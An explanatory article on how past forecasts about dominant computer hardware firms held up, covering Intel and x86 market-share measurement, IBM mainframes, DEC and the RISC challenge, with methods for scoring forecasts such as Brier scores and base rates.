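# How well forecasts that dominant computer hardware firms would last or fall have held up: Intel, x86 and other cases

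## What it means to forecast that a market leader will last

A market leader is the firm with the largest share of a stated market by a stated measure. Intel leads the market for x86 processors, the chips that run most personal computers and many servers. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) gives Intel 66.1% of the x86 chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, based on a count by Mercury Research. A durability forecast is a prediction that such a leader will keep its position until some date or lose it by then. Journalists, investors, scholars and rival executives have made such forecasts about computer hardware for decades. Some said that IBM's large mainframe computers would disappear, others that x86 would give way to simpler designs, and some now say that Nvidia will lose its dominance in the chips that run artificial intelligence. It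 is usually easy to find out what happened to these firms, but often harder to establish exactly what the forecasters had predicted.

### Processors, instruction sets and platforms

A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions, and it can carry out only the commands in its instruction set, which is a fixed list. Programmers usually write source code in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it into the commands of one instruction set. The result, called a binary, is what most customers buy or download, and it does not run directly on a processor with a different instruction set. Two instruction sets, x86 and Arm, dominate computing today. Intel introduced x86 with its 8086 chip in 1978, and Intel and its rival AMD now make almost all x86 chips. Nearly all phones use Arm, which the company of the same name licenses to many chip makers.

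A platform usually grows around an instruction set. *Mobile Computing*, a paper by the economists Bresnahan and Greenstein on the contest between phone makers, defines a platform as a base of compatible components on which firms and users build applications. An early example was IBM's System/360 of 1964, a family of machines at very different prices that could all run the same programs, so a customer who outgrew a small machine could buy a larger one and keep the software. The x86 PC is another. Developers write for the platform with the most users, and users buy the platform with the most programs, which makes an established platform hard to displace.

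The rest of the inertia comes from switching cost, meaning what a customer must spend to move to another platform, including rewriting software and retraining staff. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, measured part of it at Google, which has been making its software run on Arm as well as x86. They used a language model to sort the 38,156 code changes made for the move. About 84% were edits to build and configuration files, many of them a single line, and about 1% were changes to the program code itself. The engineers had expected the work to be extremely difficult, but found that it consisted of a very large number of small tasks. By the time of the paper, Google had moved about 30,000 of the more than 100,000 software packages it had to consider.

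Google could do this because it has the source code of its own programs and can recompile them. A company that bought a binary from a supplier twenty years ago can't, so it has to wait for the supplier or run the old program through a translator, as Apple's customers did when Apple moved its Macs from x86 to Arm. The switching cost therefore depends on the customer and the decade, and a forecaster who applies a 1990s estimate to a cloud company in 2026 will overrate it. Switching costs also don't hold customers forever. Christopher and colleagues list Alpha, MIPS, SPARC, Itanium and VAX among the extinct instruction sets, and each of them once had paying customers with software to lose.

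Customers can be tied to a platform without being tied to one firm. An x86 customer can switch from Intel to AMD without rewriting software. A forecast that x86 will last and a forecast that Intel will last therefore need separate scores.

### Three ways to lose a lead

In the simplest case, a market leader loses rank because another firm overtakes it. A leader loses share when its percentage of the market falls, whether or not it stays first. It loses importance when it stays first in its market but growth and profit move to another market.

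A firm's market share and its rank do not always move together. Hewlett-Packard was the largest PC maker in the world in the last quarter of 2011, with 16% of units by the research firm Gartner's count, as CRN's *Analysts See Decline In Worldwide PC Shipments, HP Market Share* reported. In the third quarter of 2025 its successor, HP Inc, had 19.8%, according to IDC (2025), but it had fallen behind Lenovo, which had 25.5%. (Gartner's and IDC's methods differ somewhat, but both exclude tablets.) Intel has kept its lead while losing share. In the second quarter of 2026 its share of x86 processors for PCs and servers fell below 70% for the first time since 1995, as *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reported. At 69.3%, it was still selling more than twice as many as AMD.

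Intel's position in servers is also an example of a loss of importance that is still under way. Intel shipped 65.5% of x86 server processors in that same quarter, according to Martin. But Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at IDC, found that servers without x86 processors had reached 44.8% of the server market, and that servers built around graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, brought in $87.4 billion of the market's $166.3 billion. The lead in x86 servers is therefore worth a smaller part of the whole market than it used to be, and figures for x86 share alone don't show this decline.

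How a market leader's fate is classified can depend on how the market is defined. Research in Motion's BlackBerry was the dominant smartphone for business use. When Apple brought out a phone that appealed to consumers, BlackBerry ended up, in the words of Bresnahan and Greenstein, as "a very small platform in a very large market". An observer could have classed BlackBerry either as the leader of a business-phone category that was ceasing to matter or as a smartphone leader that was losing its rank.

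### An invented market of 100 chips

Suppose Firm A sells 80 of the 100 chips in a market in 2025, and a forecaster predicts that A will still lead that market in 2030. In 2030, A sells 60 of the market's 100 chips at $100 each, and Firm B sells the other 40 at $200 each. By then a new kind of device, the tablet, has appeared, and Firm C has sold 60 chips to tablet makers.

| How one counts in 2030 | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | "A will still lead" |
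|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) | – | right |
| Revenue | $6,000 (43%) | $8,000 (57%) | – | wrong |
| Units, with tablet chips | 60 (37.5%) | 40 (25%) | 60 (37.5%) | undecided: a tie |

The facts are the same in every row. A forecaster who said that A was "losing its grip" could also claim success, because A's unit share fell by 20 points.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026), AMD sold 33.2% of x86 server processors in the first quarter of 2026 but took 46.2% of the revenue, because its chips sold for much more on average. Intel sold about two chips for each of AMD's, yet was less than four percentage points from losing its majority of the revenue.

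The tablet row has a close counterpart in the last quarter of 2011. Gartner (2012) reported that HP had kept first place in PCs, while the research firm Canalys announced that Apple had taken it with 17%, in a release that Engadget's *Canalys* (2012) reprinted. Canalys counted tablets, but Gartner's table left out "media tablets such as the iPad", according to the note that MacDailyNews (2012) reproduced. Apple's 20 million machines were 15 million iPads and five million Macs. Tablets made up 22% of the 120 million machines in the Canalys total, which leaves about 94 million ordinary PCs, close to Gartner's 92.2 million. The two firms' sales counts were similar, but they disagreed about whether tablets were PCs, and Apple's share was 17% with tablets and about 5% without them.

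Whether a forecast held up can depend on which processors are counted, even when the figures come from a single research firm. Mercury Research put Intel's share of PC and server processors at 69.3% in the second quarter of 2026. When Mercury also counts chips for game consoles, embedded equipment and connected devices, the figure is 65.9%, as Martin explains. On the wider count, Intel had already slipped to 69.1% in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures in Lilly, while on the narrower one it stayed above 70% until the spring of 2026. A forecast that Intel would hold 70% through the end of 2025 was therefore right on the narrower count and wrong on the wider one. Mixing the two counts can also distort the trend. Comparing the narrower 69.3% for the second quarter of 2026 with the wider 66.1% for the third suggests that Intel lost three points, when its share on the wider count rose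 by 0.2 points.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast that a stranger could score names a market, a measure, a threshold and a date, and ideally gives a probability. Naming the market includes specifying which products count. IDC, for example, states that its PC figures include desktops, notebooks and workstations but exclude tablets and x86 servers. The forecast should also specify whether it measures units or revenue, and whose figures will be used. The threshold defines what counts as keeping or losing the lead, including how to treat ties, which IDC declares when two firms' shares are within a tenth of a percentage point. "HP is finished" is too vague to score, but "HP will not be first in IDC's count of worldwide PC shipments for the third quarter of 2025" can be scored, and would have been right.

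The probability matters because words are imprecise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led a multi-year forecasting tournament, has collected the ranges people attach to common phrases. In *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock 2016), "it might happen" covers anything from 9% to 64%, and "a real possibility" anything from 22% to 89%. Numerical forecasts can be scored. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Someone who gives a leader an 80% chance of staying first scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One bad result proves little, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The score is meaningful only over many forecasts. Few historical forecasts about hardware firms gave a probability,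 so for most of them a reader can check only the direction and, if there was one, the date.

Leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of a forecast protects the forecaster. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes prominent pundits who make dramatic claims this way and calls the habit a survival skill, because the audience remembers a vivid scenario and nobody can show that it failed to happen. A forecaster who says "X is doomed" can claim to be right if X collapses, can say the decline has begun if X loses five points of share, and can say the end has not come yet if X prospers for ten years. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that Apple was "already dead", one of several such remarks in Scientific American's *Use It Better*. A Forrester Research analyst had said the year before that Apple "as we know it" was cooked, a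 qualification that makes the forecast compatible with almost any later outcome, since Apple did change a great deal. *Fortune* made a forecast with a clear outcome and date in February 1996, when it wrongly told readers that Apple would cease to be independent by the time they read the story.

A forecast can look precise and still lack a market and a threshold. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share". Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, sets two later figures against the remark. The iPhone had 42% of American smartphones, which makes Ballmer look absurd, and 6% of all mobile phones in the world, which makes the remark defensible. (By revenue or profit it would be much harder to defend.)

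### Calling the fall too early, and assuming there will be none

People who forecast about market leaders make two opposite mistakes. Some predict the fall too early. They see that a challenger's product is faster or cheaper and conclude that customers will switch, but customers are weighing the full cost of switching. The best-known case is the columnist Stewart Alsop's 1991 prediction that the last mainframe would be unplugged in March 1996. Enthusiasm for a new category leads to the same mistake. Bill Gates told a trade show in 2002 that the Tablet PC would be the most popular form of PC sold in America within five years. Nine years later, tablets of every make were 22% of Canalys's worldwide PC total. Forecasters who are early tend to claim credit when the event finally comes, but the date was part of the forecast. If a company abandoned a platform because of a five-year warning and the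 platform thrived for another twenty years, the company would have paid for the move long before it needed to.

The other mistake is to assume that the present leader will stay in the lead. Quarterly tables show its share, but the product that will displace it may not yet count as part of the market. Bresnahan and Greenstein explain why this mistake is easy to make with platforms. Inertia protects the leader for a time, but technical opportunities keep building up outside the platform. When an opening arrives, rivals enter with radical changes, and the leader's commitments to its existing customers and developers make it hard to follow. A long period without a serious challenge is therefore weaker evidence that the leader is safe than it appears.

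### Why lists of famous bad predictions mislead

Much of what people believe about these forecasts comes from collections of embarrassingly bad predictions, and Scientific American's is typical. Its compiler picked the entries for being wrong, so the list cannot show how often forecasters are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 forecasts about Apple in the 1990s had been sound, the list would look the same. It includes the Apple quotations because Apple survived, and would leave out a 1996 article that correctly called another computer maker doomed. Some entries are not even real predictions. According to the list, there is no evidence that Gates ever said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and he denies it.

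Reading everything published in a period and counting the forecasts is a better method than collecting famous quotations. The marketing scholars Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho did this in 2004 for forecasts of computer demand made between the mid-1940s and 1964, in work that the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises. Experts guessed too low only before 1950. They were then wildly optimistic until about 1958, when their forecasts became realistic. The often-quoted estimate of a world market for about five computers, supposedly made by Thomas Watson in 1943, therefore gives a false idea of what informed people expected for most of the period. The study covered demand rather than market leadership, but famous quotations about market leaders can mislead in the same way.

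Even reading every published forecast leaves a gap, because people seldom write down a forecast that nothing will change, such as that Intel will be first again next year. The surviving record therefore contains too many predictions of a fall. A reader who tallies them will find a poor hit rate for the people who expected change, but will have no comparable rate for the larger number who expected none.

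One way around this is to start from a group of past market leaders, chosen without regard to how they ended, instead of from quotations, and see what became of them. The group is a reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome, such as loss of rank within ten years, occurred in it. The hazard rate is the chance that a leader still in place at the start of a year loses its place during that year. Economists have measured hazard rates for real markets, but an invented rate of 5% every year shows how they work. At that rate, someone who predicts each January that the leader will fall within twelve months will be wrong 19 times in 20. The leader's chance of lasting ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, and its chance of lasting twenty is about 36%, so a forecast that it will last twenty years will be wrong nearly two times in three.

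Choosing the reference class is difficult. A forecaster who asks about Intel could use all leading manufacturers, all leading chip makers, or only the owners of platforms that customers find expensive to leave. The last group resembles Intel most closely, but it has so few members that one firm's fall can change the base rate a good deal.

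## IBM mainframes and the forecasts of their end, 1964 to 2026

A mainframe is a large central computer that keeps the records and processes the transactions of a whole organisation, such as a bank's accounts or an airline's bookings. IBM has led this market since the 1950s. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Became of Mainframes?*, pundits have regularly predicted that mainframes would soon be extinct, yet banks still depend on them. The reasons mainframes have lasted go back to a decision IBM made in the early 1960s.

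### The System/360 as the first platform

Before 1964 IBM sold several incompatible lines of computers, including the 1401 for business records and the 7090 for scientific calculation, and customers who moved between them often had to rewrite their programs. IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964 to replace these lines. Its models shared one instruction set and a standard way of connecting disks, tape drives and printers to the processor, so customers could replace the processor and keep their printers.

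Bresnahan and Greenstein gave this account in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), before they wrote about phones. They treat the System/360 as the first computer platform, because IBM, its customers and outside suppliers could all invest in something that would outlast any single machine. Much of that investment was sunk, meaning that they could not get the money back by selling what they had paid for. IBM spent money on processor designs, an operating system and a sales force that knew its customers' businesses. The customers spent money on programs and training, and reorganised their offices around the computer.

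Customers' investment in software protects a platform only if the platform can also improve. Computer hardware was getting cheaper so quickly that a design frozen in 1964 would have been uncompetitive within ten years. IBM relied on backward compatibility. The System/370 of 1970 ran System/360 programs, so customers could buy newer hardware without giving up their existing software.

Moving to a new generation of hardware is hard to organise, because customers and software writers each wait for the other to move first. IBM could overcome this because it controlled the processor, the operating system and the main peripherals, and could schedule changes to all of them together. Customers then moved when it suited them. Many programs from the 1960s can still run on IBM's current mainframe, the z17.

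### Why there are few platforms

Compatibility explains why customers stayed, but not why so few rival platforms emerged to compete with IBM's as the market grew many times larger. Bresnahan and Greenstein address that question using the work of the economist John Sutton, whose *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) deals with industries that stay concentrated however large they become.

In the simple model of competition that Sutton starts from, any firm can enter a market with total sales of S by paying a fixed cost F. Each of N firms earns S/N² before paying the entry cost, so firms keep entering until N is about √(S/F). If S is 100 times F, the market has room for ten firms. If sales then grow a hundredfold, it has room for a hundred.

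Now suppose a firm can spend more than F to get a better product. A better product earns more in a larger market, so as S grows the leading firms spend more, and any newcomer has to match them. F then rises roughly in step with S, so the ratio between them stays about the same, and so does the number of firms. Sutton calls these costs endogenous because the firms' own competition sets their size.

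The argument depends on four conditions. Firms must be able to improve the product through upfront spending they can't recover. Further spending must keep improving it, with no early limit. The improvement must add little to the cost of each unit. And enough buyers must agree on which product is better for large numbers of them to move to it. Business computing met these conditions well. An operating system costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and there was always something to add to it. Banks, insurers and government departments also wanted broadly similar things.

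Those buyers, though, were comparing platforms. For an insurer, the quality of a computer includes the programs available for it, the supply of people who know how to run it and the range of disks that plug into it, and customers and outside companies pay for much of this. Sutton's limit therefore applies to the number of platforms, and several firms may share one. Gene Amdahl, an architect of the System/360, founded a company that from 1975 sold processors able to run IBM's software, so a customer could buy one and keep its programs. The theory supports a forecast that the mainframe platform will last, but it supports the same forecast for IBM only as long as IBM controls the platform.

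### How challengers reached IBM's customers

Large companies that attacked IBM directly did badly. General Electric sold its computer business to Honeywell in 1970, and RCA, whose machines imitated the System/360, left the business in 1971. The challengers that eventually hurt IBM started with buyers it barely served, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call indirect entry. Sutton's fourth condition helps explain this, because laboratories and banks wanted different things from a computer.

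A laboratory that wanted a computer to control an instrument had little use for IBM's accounting software or sales force. It wanted a cheap machine, and its engineers could write the programs themselves. From the 1960s, such buyers could turn to makers of minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single department. PC makers did the same for individuals from the 1970s. Neither had to persuade a bank to abandon a working system. As each platform gained its own programs and trained users, its customers became reluctant to switch, just as large companies were reluctant to leave IBM. The hardware also improved, and by the late 1980s networks could link small machines that were fast enough for much office work.

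The newer platforms entered IBM's market only then, through client/server computing. A PC on the desk, the client, handled the screen and part of the work, and a shared machine, the server, kept the data. A company could now choose between a mainframe and a group of smaller machines for the same job, so platforms that had developed separately suddenly competed for the same customers. Bresnahan and Greenstein call the result the "competitive crash" of the early 1990s. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. Early in 1994 Alsop wrote in *‘Mainframe Renaissance’ Is Really the Revenge of the Non-Techies* that IBM's mainframe sales had fallen by nearly half in five years.

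IBM directed the development of every important component of its mainframes. For its 1981 PC, however, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and other firms soon made compatible machines. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this divided technical leadership, meaning that different firms control different key components of one platform. A firm that controls one component can take the lead from another without customers having to leave the platform. IBM's older businesses also got in the way of its PC business, and it lost direction of the platform to Intel and Microsoft while the platform flourished. In 1985, a forecast that the PC would last would have seemed much the same as a forecast that IBM would keep directing it, but only the first was right.

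This account fits the history closely, as expected of one written after the crash. It is more useful for predicting where a serious challenge will come from than when it will come. A reader in 1980 could not have used it to tell whether the small machines needed ten more years or thirty.

### DEC, a challenger that fell in its turn

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), founded in 1957, was the most successful minicomputer maker. It sold to scientists and engineers, and its PDP-8 of 1965 cost about $18,000, a small fraction of the price of a typical mainframe. In 1977 DEC introduced the VAX, a family of compatible machines that did for minicomputers much of what the System/360 had done for mainframes. Ordinary businesses began to buy it, and by the late 1980s DEC was the world's second-largest computer company, after IBM.

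DEC then tried to move further upmarket with its own mainframe, the VAX 9000, which it announced in 1989 and which sold poorly. By that time engineers, its original customers, were turning to workstations, powerful desktop machines from firms such as Sun, and offices were turning to PCs. These newer platforms had grown up outside DEC's market, as DEC had grown up outside IBM's. Compaq, which had begun by making IBM-compatible PCs, bought DEC in 1998.

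A forecaster in 1985 could have correctly seen that small machines threatened the mainframe and still backed the wrong firm. DEC had the best claim to be IBM's successor, but it came out of the crash in worse shape than IBM, partly because its engineering customers wrote their own programs and could leave more easily than IBM's banks could.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters in the 1970s tended to expect the future of computing to come from successors to the leading machines of the day. In 1976 SHARE, an association of IBM customers, published a study of data processing from 1980 to 1985. According to a retrospective column published by USENIX (2005), a computing association, the study covered successors to the System/360 and 370 and to the large Univac and Honeywell machines, but not successors to "small, stand-alone minicomputers". That boundary was sensible for a study of large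 data centres, but it left out the class of machine from which much of the challenge to mainframes would come.

By 1991 the challenge was visible, and forecasters made the opposite mistake. Alsop predicted the end of the last mainframe for 15 March 1996. It is uncertain where the forecast first appeared. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Alsop eating his words* describes it as something Alsop wrote, whereas Planet Mainframe's *A Quick Look Back* (2021) describes it as an announcement at a conference. In a discussion that Flass (2013) began in *Death of the mainframe*, readers searched old issues of the trade weekly *InfoWorld* but found only later references, one of which pointed to a panel discussion. The versions agree on the date, which is what matters for the score.

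Alsop stood by the forecast as its date approached, and in a 1994 column called the mainframe's apparent revival "the last gasp of a dying technology". Alsop reasoned that suppliers had every economic incentive to make small, cheap components that anybody could plug in, so the centrally controlled part of a company's computing would keep shrinking. This described the next decade fairly well, but Alsop was wrong to conclude that the central part would disappear, and conceded the mistake in 2002.

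Some customers did what Alsop expected. In *How to turn off your mainframe, c.1995*, the journalist Strom (1995) described how the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American power companies, switched off its mainframe on 2 March 1995, a year ahead of Alsop's deadline. Its computer staff had prepared with seminars and weekly lunches with users. Others found it much harder. A year later, in *How to get rid of your mainframe (c. 1996)*, Strom (1996) reported meeting unhappy staff who had been told to move mainframe data to internal websites. The first obstacle Strom listed was the mainframe's security system, which would be hard to reproduce. The forecasts of extinction did not account for the very different switching costs of a trade association and a large bank.

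An archive at Elon University holds forecasts from the early 1990s with their original sources. Its compilers were collecting statements about the coming internet, so mainframes appear only occasionally, but they did not choose the entries for being wrong. In one entry, dated both 1994 and 1995 in the record, the magazine *Upside* asked five technologists how many traditional mainframes would be left in the world in 2000. Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, answered "2,156". Robert Lucky, of the telephone research company Bellcore, claimed not to know what a traditional mainframe was and suggested that every desktop computer might secretly be one.

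The other three answers were more serious. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft expected a surprisingly large number of mainframes to survive, because a company with a working machine and an unchanging application would have little incentive to move. He was right about the reason, but he also said nobody would be buying new mainframes, and IBM brought out a new one, the z900, in 2000. John Warnock, who ran the software company Adobe, saw a good chance that computing would return to central machines that looked more like large servers than traditional mainframes. That describes the cloud data centres of the 2010s well, though it came true well after 2000.

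Gordon Bell, who had led the development of the VAX at DEC, offered two scenarios. In the conservative one, the number of mainframes hardly changed and spending on them grew by 5% a year, making the market 34% larger after six years. In the radical one, spending fell by 10% a year, making the market 47% smaller. Bell attached no probability to either, and almost any result would have fallen between them. Bell was less careful in *Computerworld* in 1995, in another entry at Elon University, telling readers they could "say good-bye to mainframes, proprietary minicomputers, servers and workstations" because networks of cheap PC-type machines would replace them. Minicomputers like the VAX and workstations of the old kind did largely disappear, but IBM's mainframes did not.

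Two 1991 forecasts that did not directly concern mainframes held up better. According to Elon University, David Andrews wrote in *Byte* that client/server computing would rise and change the way people worked, which it did. According to another Elon University record, the futurist Paul Saffo suggested in the *New York Times* that size and historical baggage might keep the new alliance of IBM and Apple from responding in time. The alliance did disappoint. But Saffo had written "may" and had meant both companies, and Apple went on to make the iPhone, the most profitable information appliance of all.

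| Forecast | Mainframes vanish or stop selling | Mainframes lose importance |
|---|---|---|
| Alsop, 1991: the last one unplugged on 15 March 1996 | wrong | right |
| Andrews, 1991: client/server computing will rise | no forecast | right, by implication |
| Myhrvold, for 2000: many left, no new ones bought | wrong on new purchases | right |
| Warnock, for 2000: centralised again, on large servers | no forecast | right |
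| Bell, 1995: good-bye to mainframes | wrong | right |
| Bell, for 2000: two scenarios | too wide to score | too wide to score |

None of these forecasters predicted that another firm would overtake IBM in mainframes, and no firm has. Amdahl and Hitachi, which sold IBM-compatible mainframes, left that business around 2000, so IBM's share of this type of mainframe rose while forecasts that mainframes would die out were proving wrong.

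### IBM kept the market and lost command of computing

In 2020 the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that IBM's installed base of mainframes, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), was more than ten times larger than in 2000. *The Mainframe Paradox*, an essay in the newsletter 94040, reprints the passage. MIPS measures computing capacity, not the number of machines or customers. Evans describes the mainframes as sitting "inside the same big companies". Few new customers were arriving, so the growth came mainly from these companies needing more capacity.

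Much of the mainframe's extra work came from the technologies that were supposed to replace it. Banks and airlines built websites and then phone apps that used records still kept on the mainframe. The essay cites a 2014 IBM paper describing how a customer who used to check a balance at a cash machine once a week now opened an app every day, and how large numbers of people checked at once on payday. Visa's volume grew sevenfold between 2008 and 2025.

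Tenfold growth in twenty years is about 12% a year, which is good for a technology in decline but slow for computing. A processor that doubled in speed every two years would have become about a thousand times faster in that time. IBM's mainframes could therefore do ten times as much work while accounting for a shrinking share of the world's computing.

Recent revenue needs similar care, because customers buy heavily when a new model appears and then stop. IBM (2026) reported that IBM Z, its mainframe line, took in 51% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The z17 had then been on sale for about a year. IBM's finance chief, James Kavanaugh, told analysts that it had brought in over $1 billion more than the previous model did in its first year. He also expected three to four times the hardware revenue to follow in software, storage, maintenance and financing. The second quarter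 was the first in which the z17 had also been on sale a year earlier. IBM reported that mainframe revenue fell 42% that quarter and a further 20% in the third.

The table adds two earlier quarters. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from the Futurum Group's *IBM Q3 FY 2025*, and the figure for the fourth comes from 94040. The last column shows Transaction Processing, the software that IBM sells mostly to mainframe customers.

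| Quarter | IBM Z revenue against a year earlier | Transaction Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +59% (without currency effects) | down |
| Q4 2025 | +67% | – |
| Q1 2026 | +51% | +6% |
| Q2 2026 | −42% | −8% |
| Q3 2026 | −20% | +9% |

Mainframes appear to be booming in the table's first three rows and collapsing from the fourth row on. The two third quarters together give a fairer view. Without currency effects, third-quarter revenue rose 59% in 2025 and fell 19% in 2026, which leaves it about 29% higher than in 2024.

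The second-quarter fall was still much worse than IBM had expected. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, warned shareholders on 14 July (Krishna, 2026, *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*), and the shares dropped more than 25% that morning (Whiting, 2026, *IBM Shares Plummet On Q2 Earnings Warning*). He said that in the last weeks of June customers had moved their spending to servers, storage and memory, which were scarce and about to become more expensive. A week later he called this "deferral and not destruction" (CRN, *IBM CEO Krishna*). A third of the largest delayed projects had already closed, and he would normally expect two-thirds to three-quarters to close within six months, so the claim can be checked in January 2027. Third-quarter results are mildly encouraging for it. Slow z17 sales had also reduced demand for mainframe software in the second quarter, and by the third the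 software was growing again, although against a weak quarter the year before (Wheatley, 2026, *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back*).

Krishna's explanation is believable, but it is also evidence that the mainframe has become much less important. In 1970 a large company planned its computing around its mainframe, whereas in 2026 it could delay buying one for a few months to secure memory chips. IBM's whole infrastructure segment, which also includes maintenance, other servers and storage, had revenue of $3.8 billion in the second quarter. IDC's figure for the whole server market is more than forty times as large.

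### The 2026 forecast that AI will free the customers

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that customers could use its coding tool, Claude Code, to modernise old systems written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that much mainframe software still uses. IBM's shares fell about 13% that day. According to 94040, investors feared that AI agents would automate the move from mainframes to other machines, which earlier programmes by Amazon, Google and Microsoft had failed to achieve on a large scale.

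The new forecast rests on a better argument than the one of 1991 because it addresses the cost of leaving the mainframe. Forecasters in 1991 pointed to how cheap the new hardware was and underrated that cost. If a bank's forty years of programs tie it to the mainframe, and a machine can rewrite them cheaply, then the sunk investment at the centre of Bresnahan and Greenstein's account is worth much less to IBM.

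Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, replied that AI strengthens the case for the mainframe. He argued that translating COBOL into another language does not move a complex, interdependent system to different infrastructure. AI also helps customers who stay on the mainframe, because the engineers who wrote the old code have retired and a tool that can explain and tidy it makes it usable again. Krishna said that customers who had deployed IBM's coding assistant for mainframes were increasing their capacity three times faster than those who had not.

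The number is weak evidence, because companies that buy a mainframe coding tool from IBM are likely to have already decided to expand, and would probably have grown faster even without it. Thomas's first point is stronger, and Google's move to Arm offers some support, because very few of the changes touched the program code. But most of the other changes were routine work that software agents also do. A mainframe customer has harder things to replace, including the database, the transaction software and the security system that worried Strom's acquaintances in 1996. Thomas has shown that the job is much larger than translation, but not that AI can't do it.

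The results so far are inconclusive. Mainframe revenue rose 51% in the quarter in which Anthropic made its announcement, but large companies take years to plan a migration and would not have cancelled orders within weeks. The slump that followed may suggest that customers had begun to leave, but the recovery in Transaction Processing revenue is evidence against that. Departing customers would also be cutting their software, although contracts could delay the effect.

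The forecast also lacks a threshold and a date. A testable version would be that IBM's installed mainframe capacity, in MIPS, will be lower at the end of 2031 than at the end of 2026. Hardware revenue would be a poor test unless the forecaster compared total sales of one model with total sales of the next, because revenue has risen by half within a year and has also fallen by two-fifths within a year.

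## Forecasts that x86 would be replaced, 1987 to 2005

By 1988 the x86 instruction set used in PCs was ten years old, and many chip designers thought it clumsy. They expected computer makers to move to RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processors, which use simple, uniform instructions. Over the next fifteen years or so, forecasters named one successor to x86 after another, the last being Intel's own Itanium. They were mostly right about the engineering but misjudged the economics. Every forecast of outright replacement from this period failed, and in 2026 x86 still runs most PCs and many servers.

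### Why engineers expected RISC to win

Intel designed the 8086, the first x86 chip, as a stopgap. The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of processors, recounts that Intel was counting on a more ambitious design, the iAPX 432, which was still years from ready. In 1979 the 8086 often came third, behind chips from Motorola and Zilog, when equipment makers chose a processor. Its one advantage was that programmers could automatically convert code written for Intel's earlier 8080 chip, and so bring existing applications across quickly. IBM then chose a cheaper version, the 8088, for its 1981 PC. An engineer who judged x86 purely as a design had good reason to expect something better to come along.

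x86 instructions vary in length from one byte to fifteen, and a single instruction can fetch a number from memory, add to it and put the result back. RISC instructions are nearly all the same length, and each does one small job. This matters because a processor works like an assembly line, which engineers call a pipeline: while one part carries out an instruction, another is already decoding the next. Uniform instructions keep the line moving, and irregular ones hold it up. Simpler control circuits also left room on the chip for more registers, the fast storage slots where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. A typical RISC chip had 32 of them for general use, and x86 had eight.

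The argument rests on a formula in which a program's running time is the number of instructions, times the average clock cycles per instruction, times the length of a cycle. Suppose a program needs 100 million x86 instructions at five cycles each, or 500 million cycles. A RISC chip might need 130 million instructions, because each does less, but at 1.5 cycles each they take 195 million cycles. At the same clock speed, the RISC chip finishes about 2.6 times sooner. These numbers are invented, but Intel's 386 of 1985 did take several cycles for a typical instruction.

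RISC also had powerful backers, including nearly every large computer maker outside the PC business by around 1990. Sun Microsystems, which led the workstation market, introduced its SPARC design in 1987. MIPS, which grew out of research at Stanford University, sold its chips to other computer makers. Motorola brought out the 88000 in 1988, IBM launched a line of RISC workstations in 1990, and DEC followed with Alpha in 1992. Hewlett-Packard had its own design, PA-RISC. Intel hedged with a RISC-style chip, the i860, in 1989.

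### What a specialist journal forecast

*Microprocessor Report* was a newsletter for people who designed and bought processors. In August 1997, its editors reprinted 19 items from the previous ten years in MicroDesign Resources' *Fantastic Forecasts*, with a short verdict on each. They chose the items, and nobody outside the newsletter knows what they left out, so the collection can't show how often forecasts from the period were right. It is still more useful than a list of famous blunders, because the editors included some of their own mistakes and most of the forecasts come with reasons. The table covers the forecasts relevant to x86 and its RISC rivals.

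| Forecast | Editors' verdict in 1997 | Score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988: the 386 family will dominate IBM-compatible PCs for at least a few years | right | right, and much too cautious |
| June 1988: Motorola's 88000 will be the leading high-end RISC chip for general computing | overestimated | wrong |
| June 1988: SPARC will matter because of Sun, but the 88000 and AMD's 29000 will eclipse it | right that it would be a contender | right about Sun, wrong about the rivals |
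| June 1988: MIPS will struggle to win a significant share of the chip market | right that it would be a contender | right for computers, wrong for game consoles |
| October 1989, Roger Ross: SPARC has won | still first among workstation RISC chips | wrong outside workstations |
| June 1991, Nick Tredennick: PCs will force workstation makers into niches | happening slowly | right, but with no date |
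| May 1992: Intel's share and profit margins will inevitably decline | both had declined | doubtful on margins, far too early on share |
| August 1993: PA-RISC will survive but is unlikely to thrive | right | right |
| August 1994: Alpha will probably become irrelevant outside DEC | no other major maker had adopted it | right |

The editors called the 1988 forecasts fairly accurate overall, which is generous. The forecasts were meant to pick the winners of the "CPU wars", and they chose Motorola's 88000 as the leading RISC chip, the most contested place. Motorola gave it up within a few years and joined IBM and Apple in making a different RISC chip, PowerPC. Much of the forecasts' accuracy came from predicting that chips such as Intergraph's Clipper and Zilog's Z8000 would lose, which was fairly safe to predict. MIPS did struggle in computers, but its designs later went into the first PlayStation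 and the Nintendo 64.

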